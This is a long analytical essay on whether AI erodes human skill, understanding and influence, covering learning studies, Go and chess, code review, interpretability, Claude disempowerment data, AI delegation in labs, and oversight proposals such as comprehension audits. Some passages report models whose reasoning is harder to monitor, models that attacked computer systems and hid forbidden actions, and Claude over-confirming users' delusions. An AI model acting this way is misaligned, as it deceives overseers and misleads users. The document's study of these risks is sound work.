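These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the more curious or able programmers may have asked better questions. But the last row is encouraging, because two people let the AI write the code and still understood the result, and they took less than five minutes longer than those who delegated everything.

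The experiment measured whether people picked up a new skill in about an hour, not whether they lost skills they already had. An older study of beginners, *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023), found no harm to learning. Learners who had practised with OpenAI's Codex did about as well without it afterwards as learners who had never used it. A week later they did slightly better, though chance could explain the difference. Their training included changing code by hand after the AI had helped them write it, which may have given them the practice that many of Shen and Tamkin's participants skipped.

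People may not do that practice just because someone tells them to. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35 percent of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. About a quarter still did after clearer warnings, so the researchers had to switch recruitment platforms and check screen recordings.

Randomised trials of AI tutors in 2026 also gave conflicting results. Google DeepMind reported in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (June 2026) that eight weeks of teacher-led work with its Gemini tutor raised maths scores by 0.26 standard deviations, enough to lift an average pupil to about the 60th percentile. In *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (October 2026), Liu and colleagues compared sections of the same course in a trial with 30 instructors at an American university. Access to a tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations,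 enough to move an average student to about the 36th percentile. Having a teacher in charge may explain the better result in Sierra Leone, but the trials also differed in their students, settings and tutors.

### Essays and "cognitive debt"

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025) is better known but gives weaker evidence. Fifty-four people wrote essays in three sessions while electrodes recorded their brain activity. Eighteen used ChatGPT, 18 a search engine and 18 no tools. The ChatGPT users showed the weakest links between signals from different parts of the brain, felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble quoting from them. Eighteen people returned for a fourth session, in which the ChatGPT and no-tools groups swapped conditions. The former ChatGPT users, now writing unaided, still showed weaker links in some frequency bands, and Kosmyna and colleagues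 warned of an accumulating "cognitive debt".

Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, calculated that a study of this design would need about 159 people to have a 95 percent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, or roughly 100 for the more usual 80 percent chance. They also found that the original paper gives opposite directions for one of the fourth session's results in two places. They point out that weaker links between brain signals don't necessarily mean less thinking, since motivation or a change of strategy could also produce them.

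Their strongest objection is that the search engine users quoted their own essays as well as the people without tools did. If handing work to a tool generally built up a cognitive debt, they should have done worse. A simpler explanation is that people find it hard to quote sentences they didn't write. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that people remember less of a text when AI has written much of it, but poor evidence that ChatGPT damages anyone's ability to think. Forgetting the text could still matter for oversight, because an official who can't remember what her own report says will struggle to defend or correct it.

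### Whole professions

Small experiments can't show what is happening to millions of people. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) uses a much larger sample of 10,419 users, from 2018 to 2025, of Codeforces, a programming contest site that doesn't enforce any limit on AI use. Users whose practice records showed stronger signs of AI use improved more slowly, but only if they had no link to the teams in two elite competitions, the International Collegiate Programming Contest and the International Olympiad in Informatics. The suggested explanation is that people can't qualify for these teams without really learning to program, so qualification selects those who use AI to practise more rather than to avoid practice. That is plausible, but slow learners may also turn to AI because they are stuck.

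If the explanation is right, AI will widen the gap between people, and averages will hide much of the change. The Sierra Leone trial fits this pattern, since the stronger pupils gained most.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) also points out that experiments can measure learning only in small groups, while AI companies' usage records cover enormous numbers of people but mostly show them using skills they already have. A profession could therefore appear competent for years after its newcomers had stopped learning properly.

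If every newcomer to a profession from now on ended up 20 percent less skilled than the person who retired, average skill would fall slowly. With 30-year careers and equal numbers joining and retiring each year, newcomers would make up a sixth of the staff after five years, and average skill would have fallen by only about 3 percent. After 15 years it would have fallen by 10 percent, and half of the people who could have trained the newcomers properly would have retired. An employer that tested all its staff together might miss the early decline, which it would see at once if it tested recent recruits separately.

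### What Go players have learned from AI

Expert knowledge can grow even after machines overtake the experts. Researchers can study this in detail in Go by comparing professional games from before and after March 2016, when Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the former world champion Lee Sedol. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined 5.8 million moves by professionals from 1950 to 2021. They used a superhuman program to compare the player's chance of winning after each move with the chance after the program's best move. The quality of human moves changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016.

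Players also became better at playing new moves. Before superhuman AI, a move that took a game outside every recorded sequence scored 0.61 points lower on the researchers' quality index than a familiar move, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. After it arrived, familiar moves improved by 0.60 points and new ones by 1.11, which reduced the gap to about 0.09.

Shin and colleagues tested whether memorising the program's moves could explain the professionals' improvement. About 60 percent of human moves differed from the program's choice, and these improved too. So did replies to opponents who had just departed from the program's preferred line. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, although by move 21 about 99 percent of games no longer matched any recorded sequence, so players in those games could not have memorised the whole position.

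*How Go Players Disempower Themselves to AI*, written by a Go teacher, analyses the same research data and reaches a gloomier conclusion. It argues that all the improvement comes before move 60, while players can still imitate the AI, and that the pivotal play that follows is no better than before. Shin and colleagues can't test this claim because they studied only the first 60 moves of each game. Their argument about moves 21 to 50 is also incomplete, because a player can memorise a pattern for one corner and use it even when the whole-board position is new. The evidence supports the claim that professionals learned better openings and can adapt them when an opponent does something unexpected, but it doesn't show that they understand the whole game better.

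In *The dual edges of AI*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) studied those corner patterns directly in nearly 70,000 professional games from 2003 to 2021. After strong Go programs became publicly available in February 2017, one opening pattern that professionals had almost never played soon made up 18.7 percent of the total. The newly popular patterns were also more evenly balanced between the two players, as standard openings are supposed to be. So professionals had replaced some of their inherited knowledge with something better.

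Go play had also become more uniform. The four most popular patterns accounted for 8 to 13 percent of play for about fifteen years, then rose to 37 percent. This matters because strong Go programs have had blind spots, and players who all learn from similar programs may acquire the same ones. A field can improve on average in this way while losing alternatives it might need later.

The strongest professionals changed their openings most. Choi and colleagues think this is because the programs rate moves without explaining them, and only the best players can work out the reasons. But a record of moves would look much the same if the best players had copied the AI more thoroughly. Telling copying from understanding requires testing players on positions they haven't seen.

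### Chess grandmasters and AlphaZero

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, ran a test of this kind in chess with AlphaZero, a program that had taught itself the game without studying human play. They searched its internal activity for patterns that corresponded to plans over several moves. They kept patterns that contained something missing from human games and that another AI system could learn from examples, then turned each one into a set of puzzles.

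Four grandmasters, all rated above 2600, tried to solve puzzles based on three or four of these ideas, studied AlphaZero's analysis of the same puzzles, and then tried new ones. Judging by the percentages in the paper, they found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 52 afterwards. All four improved, though one improved by only a single puzzle.

One idea involved improving one's own pieces while restricting the opponent's, often by playing on both sides of the board at once. In one line, White gives up the queen, the most valuable piece, for a long-term advantage. The grandmaster who studied this idea solved none of its four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards. Another idea, using extra space to make up for lost pieces, didn't transfer. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle before the lesson but missed it in a similar one later.

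There was no comparison group, so the players may have improved because the second set of puzzles was easier or because they had warmed up. The researchers also didn't test whether the grandmasters remembered the ideas months later. But the study does show that people can learn at least some of what a superhuman system has learned. It also shows that this can take a lot of work, since a research team had to extract the ideas and four of the best players in the world had to study them to learn some of them.

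Most people who use such programs don't study like this. The Go teacher worked at an online school where practice games carried no ratings or prizes, and estimates that about half the students secretly used AI in at least one game and one in ten did so habitually. Many looked up a hard move out of curiosity or laziness, and told their teachers that they were still in charge of their play and still learning. The teacher believes that "AI users never find out they haven't 'got it'", which would make the decline hard to correct. This is one person's experience, offered as an illustration, and Shen and Tamkin's results partly contradict it. The AI users in their study rated their own learning lower than the other group did, so they had some idea of what they had missed.

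### What organisations know about their own code

A company can employ skilled programmers who no longer understand its software. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) notes that researchers use "cognitive debt" for two problems. Kosmyna and colleagues mean a decline in one person's mental engagement, while the software researcher Margaret-Anne Storey means the erosion of a team's shared understanding of the system it is building. Hiring better programmers would help with the first problem but wouldn't by itself solve the second, because the new staff would still have to learn how the system works and why.

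In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield looked for signs of the team problem in public AI projects at 224 organisations. They compared early 2024, before coding agents were common, with the nine months to June 2026. Programmers on these projects submit each change as a "pull request", which colleagues can review and comment on before it is added to the main code. Regular contributors nearly tripled their output, with a median increase of 183 percent.

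Throughout the period, about 80 percent of pull requests without detectable AI use had at least one review by another person. But human comments per line of code fell to 46 percent of their early-2024 level, and to 36 percent for pull requests with signs of AI use. A manager who checked only whether someone had reviewed each change would have noticed little of this decline.

If a contributor submits 2.83 times as much code and each line receives 46 percent as many comments, total comments rise by about 30 percent, since 2.83 × 0.46 = 1.30. The two figures are averages over different groups, so this is only a rough guide. But it suggests that reviewers were doing at least as much as before, and that the amount of code grew faster than their reviewing did. That supports Bodkin and colleagues' claim that the volume of code overwhelms reviewers before its difficulty does.

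Comments are an imperfect measure of understanding, though. Reviewers may have less to say if automated tools catch the obvious mistakes, or if AI writes longer code with more routine lines. A reviewer can also read a change carefully and approve it without commenting. Only 20 to 26 percent of pull requests had any comments on particular lines, even excluding accounts that submit changes in bulk. The split between AI and non-AI code is also uncertain, because the researchers found traces of AI in 17 percent of pull requests by the end of the study period and regard this as a minimum.

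The accounts that submit changes in bulk are more worrying. Bodkin and colleagues identified 42 accounts that used automated tools to merge at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter. In early 2024, other people reviewed about half of the changes from such accounts, but that share later fell below 30 percent. In projects that were active throughout the period, it fell less, to about 40 percent.

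Leading AI companies don't publish comparable figures, which is one reason Bodkin and colleagues want auditors to question staff about their own work. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." They also quote an Anthropic employee who described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." These remarks don't show how common the problem is, but they come from companies where gaps in understanding could affect the next generation of AI.

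### Understanding AI systems themselves

Programmers who fully understood their company's training code still wouldn't know how the resulting model reaches its answers. The field of interpretability tries to find this out, but two of its leading teams have recently set less ambitious goals.

In December 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a move away from what Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, call "ambitious reverse-engineering" and towards problems that bear directly on making advanced AI safe. A year later Anthropic's team made a similar change. It had mainly aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into parts and working out how the parts produce behaviour. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now gives more weight to research that can help with safety immediately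 or within about 18 months.

One of Lindsey's reasons is that reading a model's written reasoning, the easiest way to follow its thinking, is becoming less reliable. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people or other AI systems can check it for signs of trouble. But Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK AI Security Institute reached the same general conclusion in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026).

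The Anthropic team's change of plan doesn't mean that researchers know less about AI than they used to. Lindsey also cites a practical need to find out why Claude and other models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. A team that can explain one such incident has learned something useful, even if it doesn't understand most of the model. But expert knowledge can grow every year and still fall further behind the models if each new one does more of its reasoning where nobody can read it.

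Anthropic's team has had some success translating a model's internal activity into ordinary text, and the company already uses monitors based on such tools. Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence. A good test of these translations, as of any explanation from an AI system, is whether people who read them predict the model's next actions better than people who don't.

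## Whether human influence is already falling, and whether it could be regained

A translator may understand machine translation far better than she did ten years ago and still have lost half her clients to it, along with some of her bargaining power. Tests of what people know therefore can't show whether they are losing influence. That takes separate evidence, which so far comes mostly from chatbot conversations, AI companies' reports on their own work, and wage statistics.

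### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?*, published in January 2026, was the first large study of the subject. Mrinank Sharma and Miles McCain of Anthropic worked on it with Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, who had co-written "Gradual Disempowerment". They analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025.

They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values. In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might convince her that the forest is only scrubland, or pressure her into putting economic needs above wildlife when she doesn't really believe they matter more. Or she might understand the facts and her own values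 but send the council an AI-written comment that misstates her position.

Losing a skill doesn't by itself count as disempowerment. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars can still get where she wants to go with GPS. Deferring to an expert doesn't count either, unless it leads to false beliefs or to choices that go against one's values.

The researchers could seldom tell from a transcript what a person's values were, so they mostly measured the potential for a conversation to distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. A small Claude model first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the potential for each kind of distortion in the remaining conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe. For example, failing to correct a wrong statistic counted as mild, and confirming a delusion counted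 as severe.

Opus's ratings fell within one level of a human's more than 95 percent of the time, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale. A program that always answered "mild" would be within one level of the truth for every conversation except the severe ones, which matter most. The first filter also missed roughly one in ten of the conversations it should have kept. The resulting rates are good enough for rough estimates, but the researchers warn against treating them as precise.

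| What the researchers looked for | Share of conversations | Roughly one in |
|---|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% | 1,300 |
| Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% | 2,100 |
| Signs that a user had acted against her own values | 0.018% | 5,600 |
| Signs that a user was severely vulnerable, for instance in a crisis | about 0.3% | 300 |

Severe potential to distort value judgements or actions was rarer than severe potential to distort beliefs, but still occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. For a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, 0.076 percent would be 76,000 conversations.

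These averages combine topics with very different rates. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and about 5 percent of those about health, had moderate or severe disempowerment potential of some kind. The figure was below 1 percent for software development, which made up around 40 percent of all use.

When Claude distorted users' beliefs, it tended to agree too emphatically with what they already suspected, and it seldom invented things. For instance, it told people who thought they were under surveillance that the evidence was "CONFIRMED". Other users asked for the exact words to send to a partner or an ex, sent them, and regretted it. A typical complaint was "it wasn't me". In most of these conversations, users asked for the verdict or the script.

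### What users liked

Claude's users can rate a conversation thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers examined more than 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a higher share of thumbs-up than average, as did those in which users seemed to have adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average only where users seemed to have acted or judged against their own values, and these users had often expressed regret. Ratings may therefore miss distortions that users haven't noticed.

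These ratings would be dangerous if companies trained models simply to earn more of them. The researchers tested a preference model, a program that scores answers during training, on 360 invented prompts designed to bring out disempowering replies. Claude wrote 32 answers to each prompt, and those the preference model scored highest were about as disempowering as the answers in general. So this preference model didn't reward disempowerment as strongly as the users' ratings might suggest, but it did little to discourage it.

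Among the rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, sharply around June 2025. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards those topics can't fully explain the rise. But people choose which conversations to rate, and their reasons may have changed. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 rated conversations are worrying and 500 are complaints about simple mistakes. If better models cut those complaints to 100, the worrying share rises from 5 percent to more than 8 percent, even though the number of worrying conversations stays the same.

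### What a study of chats cannot show

The study covered one company's chatbot and treated each conversation separately, so it could not follow users from week to week. It also had no comparison group, so it can't show whether Claude confirms people's suspicions and tells them to leave their partners more or less often than friends, horoscopes and online forums do.

A bigger limitation is that most of what Kulveit and colleagues mean by influence can't be seen in conversations with an AI. Suppose an accountant uses Claude for a year, gets accurate answers, and makes every decision in line with her values, but then her employer replaces her with the same model. None of her conversations would count as disempowering, yet she has lost her income and her power to strike. A man who sends his ex a message that Claude wrote still has his job and his vote, even though his conversation could count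 as disempowering.

The researchers accept that society could lose influence with or without disempowerment of the kind they measured. They propose that the two are linked through competition from teams of people and AI, whose cheaper work may reflect human values less well. This is possible, but their data give it little support. The worrying conversations were mostly about private life, and they were rarest in software development, where such teams are most established. The rating scheme partly explains the low rate in software, since it counts help with technical tasks as harmless. Testing the link would require a study of what such teams produce at work.

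### Work that AI companies give to AI

Delegation has gone furthest inside the companies that make AI. Anthropic says that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its research and development, meaning that Claude did this share of the work in August with only high-level human supervision. According to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026), Claude also collaborated with people on more than 90 percent of the research, and none of the work Anthropic measured was fully autonomous.

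Two estimates bear on how much this speeds up Anthropic's research, but they use different baselines. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic did not yet believe that AI had made its research twice as fast as it would be without AI. In November Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, reported an outside estimate that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Extra staff and chips can contribute to that year-on-year increase, although the evaluators thought that AI's help accounted for much of it.

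The outside estimate came from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, after about 11 weeks of access to Anthropic's data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. This is much better than relying only on the company's word, but the public can't check the most important evidence. If people outside AI companies are losing influence over how AI develops, such secrecy may matter more than how much of the work Claude does.

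### Why work is not the same as power

An editor's power over a newspaper depends very little on how much of it she writes herself. Reporters do nearly all the reporting, but she decides what they cover and can refuse to print any story. She would start to lose power if she could no longer tell good stories from bad ones, or if refusing a story meant leaving the page blank.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, its programming agent, from October 2025 to April 2026. In a typical session, the person made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. Claude also did more work per instruction for people who knew more about the subject, so heavy delegation in these sessions was often a sign of expertise.

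However, more than half of roughly 250,000 Claude conversations in a separate study by three independent research groups involved people delegating consequential tasks, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic's Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026). It can also be hard to separate deciding what to do from deciding how to do it. A manager who tells an agent to reduce late payments has set the goal. But if the agent then chooses between sending reminders, offering discounts and cutting off poorer customers, it is making company policy, although a study might classify the choice as execution.

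Supervision also changes as the amount of work grows. In August, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working on its main internal platform at any one time. Reuters reports that the company screens every action before an agent carries it out, and that it blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than a billion actions screened. If a person spent ten seconds on each check, a billion checks would occupy about 17,000 full-time staff for a month, so software presumably does nearly all the screening. People can still decide what the software should block. But the low rate of blocked actions could mean that the agents behave well or that the screening is lenient, and someone has to investigate to find out which.

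Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how much of their AI research is done by AI, how well they oversee their agents, and how they divide their computing power. The second of these comes closest to measuring power. A better test would be to record how often people reject an AI system's plan, whether their decision stands, and what they lose by rejecting it. Anthropic passed an easy version of this test in November, when its chief executive delayed training the next model by at least six weeks, even though Claude was by then leading a large part of the research. A delay of two years while rivals went ahead would be a much harder test.

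### Labour's share of income

One measure for the economy as a whole is the labour share, the part of output that goes to workers as pay and benefits. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics initially estimated the labour share for businesses outside farming at 53.8 percent in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest in a series that begins in 1947. Estimates vary with the sectors they include and how they treat the self-employed, which is probably why Kulveit and colleagues gave a figure of about 60 percent.

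If gradual disempowerment were under way, we would expect labour's share of income to fall. It has fallen in the government's series, where it was above 60 percent for most of the second half of the twentieth century, but most of the fall came before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Economists have blamed foreign competition, weaker unions, the growth of a few dominant companies and older kinds of automation. Any of these could still be lowering the share.

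The share falls whenever output per hour grows faster than pay per hour. If AI raised output per hour by 10 percent and pay by 4 percent, a labour share of 54 percent would become

54 × 1.04 / 1.10 ≈ 51 percent.

Workers would be 4 percent better off but have a smaller share of the economy, which is relative disempowerment on a small scale. To attribute the fall in workers' share to AI, economists would need to show that it was steeper in industries that use AI heavily than in similar industries that don't.

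The 2026 evidence from workplaces is much narrower. EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* describes an April report by a working group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on more than 20 companies in four industry groups. Where the companies used AI, workers spent more time supervising automated systems and less operating processes by hand, but there was no consistent change in the skills they needed. This is evidence that jobs are changing, but not that workers as a group are getting a smaller share of income, let alone that AI has changed their share nationally.

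The labour share is a crude measure of influence. It includes the pay of chief executives and star AI researchers, so it could hold steady while most workers' share fell. It could also hold steady if companies kept paying people to approve decisions they no longer had real power to change. As EconoTimes reports, Kulveit and colleagues would also track AI's role in major corporate decisions, in law and policy, and in the production of culture. They give no timetable, so a stable labour share in 2027 would not refute them. But a long period in which AI did most of the work while pay kept up with output would be strong evidence against the economic part of their argument.

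On present evidence, people have handed a great deal of work to AI, very quickly at Anthropic, and have kept most of the power to decide what AI does there. It is still unclear whether people in general have begun to lose influence because of AI.

### When a loss is permanent

If people lost influence, they might regain it. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Mikołaj and Krzysztof Sienicki call disempowerment permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence over the long-term direction of civilisation and have permanently lost every realistic means of restoring it. Meaningful influence requires institutions through which people can shape important goals, challenge decisions and change the arrangements under which AI operates, but it doesn't require people to supervise everything AI does.

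Delegation, dependence and temporary loss of control are therefore not enough. None of the evidence from chatbots, AI companies or wages comes close to showing that even the first condition has been met.

The second condition is harder to judge because it concerns the future. The Sienickis observe that if a collapsed civilisation hasn't recovered by some date, that doesn't prove it never will. The same applies to lost influence. Much also depends on what counts as "realistic". In 1980 few people thought that Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania had a realistic way out of the Soviet Union, and all three were independent by the end of 1991. Someone who claims that a loss is permanent has to identify what would keep blocking recovery even after governments and circumstances had changed.

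In *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, Subramanyam Sahoo suggests an obstacle to regaining human influence. He expects repeated crises to use up institutions' money and experts until their ability to govern without AI falls below a critical level. He thinks no rational institution would then rebuild that ability, because human experts would be slower and more expensive than the AI already doing the work. In his simulations, institutions fall below the critical level within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 if people have formal ways to contest decisions and governments reserve some attention for slow-moving problems.

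Those dates come from the model's assumptions, not from evidence of how real institutions have declined. The economic obstacle is real, but governments often pay for things that look wasteful from day to day, such as peacetime armies and oil reserves they hope never to use. Whether a country could take back a function from AI would depend on what it had kept and how long ago people last did the work.

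### Taking back a tax office: an illustration

The numbers in this example are invented. A country employs 10,000 people to assess tax returns, choose whom to audit and hear appeals. It hands all of this work to AI, and the staff leave. Each year, 15 percent of those who could still do the job retire for good, die or forget too much to be useful. The rest will come back if the pay is high enough. Each experienced assessor can train two recruits at a time, and training takes two years, so the number of qualified people can triple every two years.

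| What taking it back requires | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Former staff who can still do the work | 8,500 | about 4,400 | about 390 |
| Time to train enough people to reach 10,000 | 2 years, with most of the work covered meanwhile | 2 years, with under half covered at first | 6 years, with almost nothing covered at first |
| Tax rules | People can still apply them | Lawmakers must simplify the newer ones | Lawmakers must rewrite most of them |
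| Records and software | Staff switch the old system back on | Engineers must update the old system | Engineers must build a new one |
| Likely opposition | Little | The AI supplier, and firms used to instant refunds | Almost everyone who has planned around the AI system |

In this example, every year of delegation adds about three and a half months to the training time. Recovery keeps taking longer, with no critical level after 15 or 20 years, until the last former assessor is gone after more than fifty years. Even then, people could learn from old manuals or from the AI itself.

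Although six years is a long time for a government to collect too little tax, the US government survived when federal revenue roughly halved between 1930 and 1932. Even after twenty years, the country in the example does not meet the first part of the Sienickis' test. It is dependent but not disempowered as long as its parliament still sets the tax rates and can order the function back.

Paris handed the distribution of its drinking water to private companies in 1985 and took it back in 2010. This was feasible after 25 years partly because people had been running the pipes and pumps the whole time, and many of them moved to the new public company. If a city delegates such work to AI, the skills may disappear instead of moving to another employer.

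Keeping a small reserve of people would make recovery much faster. If the tax office kept 1,000 assessors working on real returns by hand, it could return to full or nearly full strength in about four years, however long the AI had been in charge. Without them, recovery would take about 12 years if the country waited 40 years to begin.

A country that has handed everything over to AI would find it harder to regain control. It might need to retrain hundreds of thousands of officials, in schools that might also depend on AI, and it would have to fund this through the same tax system it was trying to replace. It could still take back one function at a time while AI ran the others, but only if the AI systems and their owners allowed it. If they could refuse, the country might already have passed its point of no return, even though people could be trained to run any single function in a few years.

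## Limits set by AI capability and limits set by human understanding

A country that wants to avoid that position has to set limits while it can still enforce them, and the four views of the danger lead to different limits. People who believe the threshold is fixed will want to keep AI systems from gaining certain abilities until people know how to contain them. If the threshold moves with human understanding, a government could let AI's abilities grow as long as the people responsible for each system still understood it. Kulveit and colleagues would consider neither rule enough, because institutions could stop needing people even if every AI system was harmless and well understood. Their critics would put more effort into making AI loyal to its users, or into protecting the elections and strikes through which people could resist.

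### Capability thresholds

OpenAI has had a policy based on capability since December 2023. The April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* names three areas in which a model could do severe harm: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In each area, the company works out how the harm might happen and sets a level of capability that it can test for. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that a model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm worse, while one with "Critical" capability could open new ones.

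According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a model with High capability, and while it is still developing one with Critical capability. An internal group judges whether the safeguards are good enough and advises the company's leaders, who make the decision.

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in cybersecurity. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High. The company was sensible not to wait for proof that the level had been reached, because a model may be able to do more than it does in a given test.

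This method suits a sudden danger from a single model, because one company holds the model, can test it before release, and can decide not to release it. The testers need to know only what the model can do, not how it works.

The self-improvement threshold does involve a comparison with people, but at a fixed date. In the 2025 version, a model reaches High if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. The threshold would not change if the researchers later lost their programming skills.

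That stability is also a weakness. Suppose a government buys a model that scores below High in every area and uses the same version for ten years. Ministries hand it one task after another, and the number of officials who can still do the work falls as fast as in the tax-office example, to a fifth of the original number after ten years. The model's scores would not have changed, so no threshold would trigger a response.

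OpenAI also handles persuasion outside the framework, through rules for how its models behave, restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations into misuse. These measures could stop a party from flooding an election with propaganda. They would do less to stop years of AI companionship from slowly changing what people want, which can happen without any misuse.

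### Why red lines are hard to draw

A red line is a limit that should trigger a strong response from developers or governments if AI crosses it. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about setting a red line for AI that does AI research. The researchers were divided, and even supporters saw serious difficulties.

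A limit precise enough to test may have little to do with the danger. A ban on "autonomous self-improvement" addresses the right worry, but nobody can say exactly when a system has violated it. A score of 80 percent on a programming test is easy to check, but harmless models might pass and dangerous ones might fail. Some of the researchers also thought that checking whether companies obey would take unacceptable surveillance. A limit set early may block useful work, while one set late may come after the danger.

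One former employee of a leading AI company called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". This seems fair, because a crude rule is harder to argue away than an expert's judgement when a company has a product to launch. Five of the researchers clearly preferred requiring companies to report their progress and let outsiders see what they were doing, but reporting has an effect only if someone has the power to act on it.

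These interviews are better evidence of which arguments researchers make than of how many researchers accept them. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and Claude sorted their answers into the categories used in the charts. In the paper's summary, 20 of the 25 put automated AI research among the most severe risks, but Bodkin and colleagues count 14 from one of its charts.

Seventeen of the researchers raised the fear that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it. One suggested treating the moment when "we can't understand how the model works at all" as a major milestone. A red line at that point would tie the limit on AI directly to human understanding, but someone would have to find out what people understood.

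### An oral examination for AI researchers

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield propose to do this in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* by questioning the people who build AI. Independent auditors would work inside a company for months, following its experiments, code and planned releases. They would then choose a "contribution" to examine, such as a new dataset or a change in how the company trains its models. Whoever directed the work and accepted the result would be accountable for all of it, even if AI agents had done nearly everything.

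Auditors could pick a contribution because it was important, because few people seemed to have reviewed it, or at random. They would study it before telling the team, then call a meeting at short notice. The team would spend about ninety minutes explaining what they had built, why they built it that way and how it might fail. They could use AI to find and display files, but not to analyse anything or compose an answer. No one on the team would need to know everything, as long as someone could answer questions on each important point.

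| Depth required | Subject |
|---|---|
| Deep understanding | The design, how the software behaves, and why the team made its choices |
| Familiarity | The main findings and the analysis of the results |
| Limited | Why the trained model behaves as it does, where the team need know no more than the rest of the industry |

Two invented cases, which Claude Fable drafted and the authors edited, illustrate the standard for passing. In one, a team describes its design well but fails when a follow-up question exposes a gap in its understanding. In the other, a team took a shortcut to meet a deadline but passes because it understands exactly what it left out. The auditors test what people know, so a team can pass with mediocre work.

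A team with a minor gap would get a conditional pass and a deadline for fixing it. If it failed, it would have to stop developing the contribution, and the company would have to hold back every system that depended on it until the team could show that it understood the work. After repeated failures, the whole department would lose its right to release anything, and the company would have to withdraw affected releases. A team could appeal, but the restrictions would usually stay in place during the appeal.

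Random audits should be enough to detect a widespread loss of understanding. If a quarter of contributions would fail an audit, the chance that 17 chosen at random all pass is 0.75^17, which is below 1 percent. But if only one in a hundred would fail, 22 audits have about a 20 percent chance of finding a failure. Random audits are therefore a poor defence against a single disastrous change that nobody understands, unless auditors have another reason to examine it.

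The table's last row is a bigger limitation. A team that knew its training code perfectly would pass even if it had no idea why the resulting model deceives people. The standard is realistic, because a stricter one would immediately stop all work on advanced AI. But if the whole industry's understanding of its models fell further behind, the requirement would weaken too.

### Costs, coaching and captured auditors

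The proposed trial would involve 22 audits over three months. It would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of the company's, not counting the work of giving the auditors access and training. That is about 45 hours of auditing per contribution and seven hours from the team. This is a small demand on the company, but finding enough auditors may be harder, since they need to know as much as the researchers they question and companies compete to hire such people.

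Teams would have a reason to prepare for the audits. Bodkin and colleagues reply that short notice leaves little time to cram and that auditors can depart from their planned questions when an answer sounds rehearsed. They also want to protect people who fail from punishment, so that nobody has much reason to cheat. This last reply is optimistic, because if a failed audit delays a product worth hundreds of millions of dollars, coworkers will know who couldn't answer, even if nobody is punished.

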